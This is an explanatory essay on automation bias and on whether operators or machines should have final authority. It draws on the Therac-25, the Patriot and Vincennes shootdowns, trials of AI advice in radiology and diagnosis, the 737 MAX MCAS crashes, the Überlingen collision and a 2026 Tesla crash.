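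The machine showed many faults as the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Many of these faults only paused the machine, and the operator could press P for "proceed" up to five times before a restart was required. Pauses were frequent, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator in Tyler, Texas, said that most malfunctions had nothing to do with the patient's safety.

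In March 1986 the Tyler machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed P, as she had learned to do. The patient had just received an enormous overdose, and the machine gave him another burst. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she couldn't hear him or see him trying to get up. He died about five months later.

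Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" fits this case better than "disuse" or "misuse", their terms for operators' errors. The operator disregarded a warning, which looks like disuse, but she also believed a dose display that was wrong and made it seem reasonable to continue. She had learned from every earlier pause that the codes were harmless, and nothing in front of her showed that this one was different. With the camera and intercom not working, it is hard to say what other evidence she was supposed to weigh.

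With 40 pauses a day, telling operators to take malfunctions seriously would probably not have worked for long. The manufacturer's eventual corrections included clearer messages, a full stop after any dose-related fault, and a hardware shutdown that did not depend on the software. Removing the easy restart after dose faults separated the dangerous alarms from the trivial ones, which operators had no way to do themselves.

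### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

While Therac-25 operators learned to disregard warnings, the US Army's Patriot crews learned to act on them fast. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and guides missiles to those it classifies as threats. In automatic engagement mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but the operator has to order the engagement.

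During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents within about two weeks. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery without causing casualties. About a week later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Machine Failing*, these incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

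The software classified the Tornado, which was returning to base, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly reply from the aircraft's identification equipment. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

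A different fault seems to have caused the loss of the F/A-18. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It noted that the coalition had flown some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. A system that mistook only one flight in 4,500 for a missile would therefore report as many false missiles as real ones. The Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast-approaching objects would be hostile and a crew that hesitated would die. In 1991, after a software timing error, a Patriot battery had failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A preference for early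 firing was understandable after that, but in 2003 the crews were applying it in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Having a person approve the decision to fire did not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. They quote a researcher who says that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system". Levels 5 and 6 are defined very differently, but they lead to the same result if the operator approves whatever the system proposes.

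The Tornado shootdown is a less clear case of automation bias, in the strict sense, than most accounts suggest. The definition requires contrary evidence, and the Patriot crew had little. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They could have doubted the classification because friendly aircraft were so common, but their training had not taught them to reason this way. Waiting was probably their best option, but they had learned to act immediately.

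### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, took off and flew towards it. The ship's new and highly automated combat system, Aegis, showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the captain had it shot down, killing all 290 people on board.

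The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before, and there were intelligence warnings of an assault that weekend. The Navy's investigators favoured "scenario fulfilment" as the explanation, in which people unconsciously distort what they see to fit the situation they are prepared for. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

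Investigators have not settled how anyone could read a climb as a descent, but *Machine Failing* gives two possible explanations. One is that an operator may have confused the aircraft's falling range with its altitude. The other is that Aegis displayed altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to subtract readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change.

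The other explanation is that a crew member used an outdated track number, the label that identifies an object on radar. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's number with one that another ship had assigned to it, then given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft, which really was descending.

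The usual summary, that the system was right and the crew misread it, fits the confusion of range and altitude much better than it fits the track numbers. If the track numbers caused the error, the system had changed the meaning of a label without any notice to the crew, much as the *McCain*'s screens left the helmsman with a wheel that did not control the steering. The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Jaffe's indicator would have helped someone who was confusing range with altitude, but for someone following the old track number, it would have confirmed the belief that the aircraft was descending.

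### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues use the two shootdowns to argue that organisations shape automation bias. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the two services have run them differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic mode | Fires unless the operator stops it | Fires unless the operator stops it |
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement as the default, in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors identify a track, even in an automatic mode |
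| Training | Critics describe "rote drills" | Teaches that the identification equipment may be faulty |
| Accident | Crews accepted wrong classifications | Crew misreported data that was correct |

They conclude that neither a bias towards the system nor one towards people removes the risk, and that policy has to fit the technology and the mission. This is sensible, and the Patriot half of the case is well supported, because the guidance, the training and the crews' behaviour are all consistent with one another.

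The Aegis half is weaker. As far as anyone can tell, the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were reporting what Aegis showed, not overruling it out of distrust. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is poor evidence of what the crew had learned. It also shows that scepticism about equipment need not lead to caution. According to the manual, sailors who get no friendly reply from an aircraft should suspect an equipment fault and try to get other aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", an instruction that might have led an operator to shoot down the Tornado too.

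Comparing one service's accident in 1988 with another's in 2003 also can't show which approach is safer. That would require knowing how many correct decisions each service made under comparable conditions, and investigators never learn of most correct decisions.

### The case against procurement

*Machine Failing* instead blames both shootdowns, like the *McCain* collision, on the way the Pentagon buys software. RCA wrote the software requirements for Aegis and sent them to the Navy, which, as Jaffe remembered it, responded with a single meeting of a few hours. A congressional audit office had been examining the tests of Aegis before the shootdown. It listed many limitations, and crews at the test ranges could guess roughly when and from where a threat would come.

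Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe had shown up in training exercises, and pilots disliked flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. After the friendly-fire shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study how alert the operators were. The project ended up reviewing 20 years of the system's development and warned against putting too much of the blame on the crews. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot units for decades, thought the acquisition process was the biggest obstacle to safer performance.

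The procurement account convincingly explains why a known defect stayed in the system for years, which is hard to explain by an operator's state of mind. It explains less about why these particular systems failed on these particular days, because the Pentagon bought much of its software the same way, including software that has never been involved in shooting down a friendly aircraft. Better procurement would not have caught every problem either. *Machine Failing* concedes that the false missile tracks in the F/A-18 case would have been difficult to discover during development.

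The two accounts differ mainly over what to fix. If the Army's habits were the cause, new doctrine and training could have helped within months. If the cause was a design that left the crew to sort out the software's identification errors, training would have been a stopgap until someone changed the software. Both causes probably contributed in the Tornado case. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited, and the crew would not have needed to wait if the system had reliably identified friendly aircraft.

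### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Accidents seldom reveal what operators would have decided without the automation, but in an experiment, researchers can choose when the advice is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had set the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

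| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI labels made radiologists much less accurate, and experience only partly protected them. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still misread more than half of the mammograms the AI had labelled wrongly.

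The figures don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so there was no unaided baseline, and the gap between 79.7 and 19.8 per cent combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

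In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable when they worked alone and 23 per cent when they saw the AI's marks. The moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 per cent, and the very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so a larger study might find that the AI affects very experienced readers too. The drop among the inexperienced readers is still a direct measure of harm, because the comparison is with the same readers unaided.

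People may follow wrong automated advice partly for reasons that have little to do with automation. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which physicians did about 40 per cent worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague. People may find it hard to set aside a suggestion once they have seen it. If so, making doctors more suspicious of computers won't solve the problem.

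These experiments mostly test errors of commission. Shin's own experiments bear on errors of omission, showing how an AI system can fail to mention something serious. He gave language models written radiology cases that contained both a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the second one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent. The cases were artificial and other language models did the scoring, so the exact rates mean little. But a doctor who is reassured when a tool reports nothing else needs to know what it was asked to look for.

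### Trials of remedies

Training people to evaluate automated advice may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. After adjustment, the group given the flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

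If the planted errors did no harm on the three other cases, the loss on the affected cases was about twice the overall loss, or 28 points. The course was evidently not enough, and the trial can't show whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. The loss is relative to physicians who got good advice, not to those who got none.

Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of this with 72 physicians with AI training, again using six cases and three planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of three AI models' judgements. The second group scored 7.6 points higher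 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, though the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one. The trial's design may also make the traffic light look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and three independent models are well placed to detect an error that none of them made. With errors that arise naturally, different models may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar material, and the light would then be green when the physician needed a warning. The base-rate problem also applies, because half the cases in the trial contained an error. In a clinic where few do, most red lights could be false.

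Explanations of the AI's reasoning have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI help, GPT-4's answer alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over the answer alone. The list gave no clear benefit.

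Showing radiologists GPT-4's reasoning seems to have done almost nothing to reduce errors of commission, although Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them to see when GPT-4 was wrong. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases. With a bare answer the figure was 25.0 or 30.6 per cent, depending on whether the few words that came with it were accurate. The gain from showing the reasoning must have come instead from radiologists following correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it wrote its reasoning out, in 80 per cent of cases against 75. When the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. All of this rests on a handful of wrong diagnoses, four in the group that saw the reasoning.

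Radiologists who saw the list did worst on this measure, giving GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Seeing five named options may make it harder to think of a sixth. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that doctors deciding how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, disliked lists. One called it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A single recommendation they disagreed with made some of them think harder about the patient.

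Explanations help only sometimes, and a review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026) suggests why. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The instruction "turn left, because the bridge is closed" is easy to check if the bridge is in sight, but an expert may take as long to check a plausible paragraph about a brain scan as to examine the scan itself.

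The last remedy is to make operators commit to their own judgement before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three methods of this general kind failed with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Operators who decide before seeing the system's advice can also stick to a wrong first opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people saw the AI's recommendation after making an initial decision, and were more likely to switch to it when they had more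 time. An operator in a hurry may therefore keep the first answer whether the advice is good or bad.

The method also depends on the operator having evidence that doesn't come from the system. A radiologist can look at the scan with the AI's marks switched off. The Patriot crew had about a minute, no view of the aircraft and a display drawn by the same software, so their own first judgment would have been based mostly on the system's output.

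## Who has the final say, the operator or the machine

The Patriot crews of 2003 could have held their fire. Designers and regulators often treat this power to overrule automation as the main safeguard against its mistakes. Several accidents have tested that safeguard, including two in which airline pilots tried for minutes to counteract their aircraft's software and failed.

### Authority and the means to use it

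Authority determines whose command takes effect when the operator and the automation give conflicting commands. An override is an action by which either one cancels the other's command. A driver who brakes cancels the cruise control, while on ice the anti-lock system releases the brakes even while the driver is pressing the pedal.

An operator can have authority over an automated system and be unable to use it. The operator must realise that the automation is doing something wrong, know which control stops it and be strong enough to work that control, all while recovery is still possible. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) quotes an American rule for airliners that pilots must initially be able to counter a failed stability system "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". This rule addresses only part of the problem, because a pilot of ordinary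 skill and strength may still not know what is pushing the nose down.

### Hard and soft limits

The two main makers of large airliners give pilots different amounts of authority at the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. Airbus uses what Kahn and colleagues call "hard" limits, which the pilot can't exceed, such as the A330's protection against stalling. Boeing prefers "soft" limits, which warn the pilot or make the controls heavier, but the pilot can exceed them by pushing hard enough.

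Kahn and colleagues reproduce an American regulator's summary of Boeing's and Airbus's automation philosophies, which are closer than their reputation suggests. Boeing's principles make the pilot "the final authority for the operation of the airplane". Under Airbus's principles, too, automation must not work against the pilot within the normal flight envelope, unless safety absolutely requires it. The two companies disagree mainly about what should happen outside that envelope.

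A hard limit lets a pilot who has to dodge another aircraft pull the stick all the way back at once without judging where the stall begins. The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load its designers allowed for in service. The aircraft landed safely with parts of its tail missing. Airbus's software would have capped the load at about half that, which might have been too little to save the aircraft, though the software might also have kept it from rolling into the dive.

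Kahn and colleagues think neither philosophy is inherently better, provided the manufacturer applies it consistently and pilots understand it. The safety record doesn't show which is better, since both makers' aircraft fly very safely. But a hard limit depends on sensors and can disappear when they fail, as it did on Air France 447.

### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

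Pilots tilt the stabiliser themselves with thumb switches so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. This is called trimming. The column moves only the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, so if the stabiliser tilts far enough, a pilot can't hold the nose up even by pulling hard on the column.

As originally delivered, according to NTSB, MCAS worked like this:

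1. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.
2. It trimmed the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches.
4. If the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

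The pilot could reverse each automatic trim command, but the reversal lasted only 5 seconds. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Two cutout switches would end it by disconnecting the trim motor, but they also disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, noted in its final report on the first accident that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this broke another of Boeing's principles, that designers should build on pilots' past training and experience.

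### The flight before Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX less than three months old. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't catch the error. When the aircraft then flew to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight.

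Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and this happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the cutout switches to off, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost immediately. He switched them off again and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

This crew had not been told about MCAS either. They found the right control by experiment, without knowing the cause of the trouble, which is some evidence that ordinary pilots could override MCAS. But they had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and still needed several cycles to see the pattern.

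The crew's report to the engineers mentioned the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The switches were the one remedy known to work, and the next crew took over the aircraft with no mention of them in the report. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors, which would have pointed the engineers to the fault.

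### Lion Air 610

That crew left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again at take-off, and the first officer soon reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. About two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the trim nose-down, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again, which deactivated MCAS.

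By extending the flaps, the crew had accidentally found a second way to stop it. But they had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim, and about three minutes later the flaps were up again. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of this.

Over the next five minutes or so, according to KNKT's timeline, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times. The captain did most of the countering, usually by holding the thumb switch for 3 to 7 seconds, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He found it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for the memorised steps, and it was the wrong checklist for the trim problem. He also had to answer air traffic controllers, who kept giving the flight new headings even though he had told them about a flight control problem.

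Then the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline includes no mention of the trim at the handover. Over the remaining 66 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 13, and the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The force on the first officer's control column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93. Certification rules allow designers to expect no more than 75 pounds from a pilot using both hands for a short time. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was OK. Everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea.

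For five minutes the captain had overridden MCAS, apparently without understanding what he was overriding. This worked as long as he undid nearly all of each movement, but it took much of his attention, and he either didn't know he was doing anything unusual or didn't explain it to the first officer. The first officer's training record included difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, but he had passed his most recent checks, and a safeguard for airline pilots has to work for weaker pilots too.

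KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT listed nine contributing factors in all, and the accident would not have happened without the others.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Pilots had more information by the time of the second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the flight manual. The change added a description of repeated nose-down trimming after a false angle reading, and an instruction to switch the trim motor off and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

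On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Soon after take-off the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. Once the flaps were up, the automatic system MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds, and the captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The captain reversed all of this second movement but not the rest of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

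This disconnected MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns to hold it level. They tried the hand wheel, but it did not bring the nose up, according to The Air Current's *Vestigial design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*, which cites the preliminary findings. The wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster, and the engines were still near take-off power. Clifford Law Offices, which has represented victims' families against Boeing, argues that the pilots might not have been strong enough to turn it without first slowing down.

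The crew then seem to have reconnected the motor, despite the instruction to leave it off. They made two very brief nose-up inputs with the thumb switches about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time, and the crash killed everyone on board.

Ethiopian 302 is the clearest case of an override that failed even though the operators knew which switch to use. The switch stopped the software but left the trim as the software had set it, and disabled the easiest way to correct it. American investigators commented in 2022 that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. They may well be right, particularly if the crew had reduced power early, but recovery required managing the speed as well as the trim, during a false stall warning that made slowing down look dangerous.

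### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS trimmed when it shouldn't. It rated the hazard "major", meaning that the failure might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The two worse ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating sets the requirements that the equipment, procedures and training must meet.

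According to the NTSB, the rating depended on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" against it. Boeing had pilots face the failure in a simulator, with the stabiliser moving as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. Those pilots therefore had only the movement to identify, while the real crews also had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

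Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for. But MCAS trimmed in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot used the thumb switches, which made it look less like a runaway. According to Clifford Law Offices, a training manual told pilots they could interrupt unwanted trim by moving the column the other way, which did not work against MCAS.

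None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The first needed several cycles, the second never used the cutout switches, and the third used them after the second burst, while the aircraft was still out of trim. Boeing had followed FAA guidance, so the NTSB recommended that the FAA also have manufacturers re-examine such assumptions for other airliners.

FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The redesign Boeing described changes all three.

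| Safety issue | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Acted on one angle reading | Acts only if both sensors agree |
| Repetition | Could trim again 5 seconds after each correction | Acts only once on a false reading |
| Amount of trim | Repeated bursts could overpower the column | A pilot can always overcome it with the column |

Pilot training now covers MCAS, but the other changes matter more because they work even if a pilot has forgotten the training. They would also have helped the Lion Air first officer, who by the end was mainly pulling on the column.

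### Überlingen

The 737 MAX crashes are the usual evidence for giving pilots the final say. An earlier collision over southern Germany supports the opposite conclusion.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The crews fly the manoeuvres themselves, so they can refuse to follow the instructions.

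On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying mostly children and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone line. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

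The 757's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb command, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS was easier to defend then than it looks now. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the airline's manual treated the controller as the more important safeguard. But the controller couldn't see the TCAS instructions either crew had received, and the Tupolev crew didn't know that the 757 was descending because it was following TCAS.

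If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both had followed the controller, the 757 would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. Following the controller was dangerous only because the other crew followed TCAS. Letting each crew choose which to follow therefore created a risk that neither created alone, even if every pilot was sensible.

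In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the standards for international flight, required pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The rule gives the machine priority over the controller, but pilots keep physical control and a narrow right to refuse. A near-collision in Japan the year before Überlingen had involved the same conflict between TCAS and a controller, so the rule could have come earlier.

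### The house in Katy, Texas

Car makers usually give the driver more authority than Airbus gives a pilot. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, near Houston, failed to turn at the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name.

Electronic data showed that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that a Tesla executive had already posted similar data and added that the pedal was still down after the crash.

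The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches about the software being "not aggressive enough". He faces a manslaughter charge, and Avila's family is suing him and Tesla.

The NTSB's preliminary account of 15 July left the probable cause of the crash open, so The Next Web's summary goes too far in saying the board found that the driver caused it. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) is more careful. The data are good evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but they don't show why the driver's foot was on the pedal.

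If he did pass out, the car treated the weight of his foot as a command. If he pressed the pedal deliberately, hardly any driver could have had a good reason to give that command there. Either way he had full authority, and a limit on it might have saved Avila. For instance, the software could have prevented the car from accelerating far beyond the speed limit towards the end of a street unless the driver released the pedal and pressed it again. This would stop an unconscious driver from accelerating that far, but not a determined one.

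### Must the operator always be able to override?

People who think the operator should have the final say usually argue that designers cannot foresee every failure, so somebody who doesn't depend on the software's sensors must be able to stop it. The 737 MAX is strong evidence for this. Boeing foresaw unwanted trimming, but not what it would look like to a crew with a faulty sensor, and the crew flying to Jakarta saved their flight by using the cutout switches.

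The argument also needs the operator to recognise the error and stop it in time, and the evidence for this is much weaker. One of the three crews managed it. Operators who understand a system less well than the pilots did, or who have less time to take over, will presumably do worse. So a cutout switch is worth having, but designers shouldn't do roughly what Boeing did and count on it when deciding how dangerous a failure is.

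The case for giving the operator the final say also needs a third premise, that the operator's commands are less dangerous than the machine's. This was false in Katy, and at Überlingen whether it was true depended on what the other crew did.

The case for giving the machine the final say depends on it having better information or acting faster than the operator. TCAS had both advantages over the Zurich controller, since it measured the closing distance directly and received the manoeuvre selected by the other aircraft's unit. MCAS acted quickly, but on a wrong reading from its single sensor.

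The two positions can be compared with a simple rule. Suppose the operator and the machine disagree, and exactly one of them is right. Let *m* be the chance that the machine is the one in error, *A* the loss if a wrong machine prevails, and *B* the loss if a wrong operator prevails. The machine should prevail if

*mA* < (1 − *m*)*B*.

In a street like the one in Katy, wrongly refusing full acceleration would usually delay a driver by a second or two, while wrongly allowing it can kill someone. If *B* is a thousand times *A*, the car should refuse even if the driver is right 99 times in 100. For MCAS, *A* was the loss of an airliner. Letting it keep trimming against the pilots would have required a tiny *m*, but *m* was far from tiny when the single sensor disagreed with everything else in the cockpit. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but in both cases the conclusion holds even if the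 estimates are far off.

### Sensors, reversibility and time

Redundant sensors reduce *m*, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. Say one sensor gives a dangerously false reading on 1 flight in 100,000. If two must agree and they fail independently, both will be wrong on at most 1 flight in 10 billion. If just 1 per cent of failures affect both sensors, because of ice or a maintenance error, the figure is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. When agreement is required, a fault in either sensor can also disable the function. That is acceptable for MCAS, which an aircraft rarely needs, but a function that has to keep working needs at least a third sensor to show which of the other two is wrong.

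Even three sensors may not be enough to keep an automated system from acting on false readings. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They later switched off part of the air data system, which removed the protection. Nobody was hurt.

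Here a hard limit acted on false data, much as MCAS did, and the pilots survived partly because they were about 30,000 feet up. This is a good reason to give operators a way to disable even a well-designed limit. The procedures should explain how to do so before pilots need it, and disabling the limit should leave them with controls they can use.

How much authority a machine can safely have depends partly on whether the operator can reverse its actions. A TCAS manoeuvre usually moves an aircraft by a few hundred feet, and the crew can return to their old altitude a minute later. A single burst of MCAS was also reversible, and the Lion Air captain reversed it again and again. Repetition made it dangerous, because each burst started from wherever the pilot had left the trim. A machine can safely have more authority if it can act only once, and by less than the operator can correct, than if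 it can keep adding to its earlier commands.

The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft up automatically when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to act. The system waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have acted already, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot can still cancel it. It has saved several pilots who had blacked out or become disoriented. An unconscious driver would need similar protection and would be unable to use an override.

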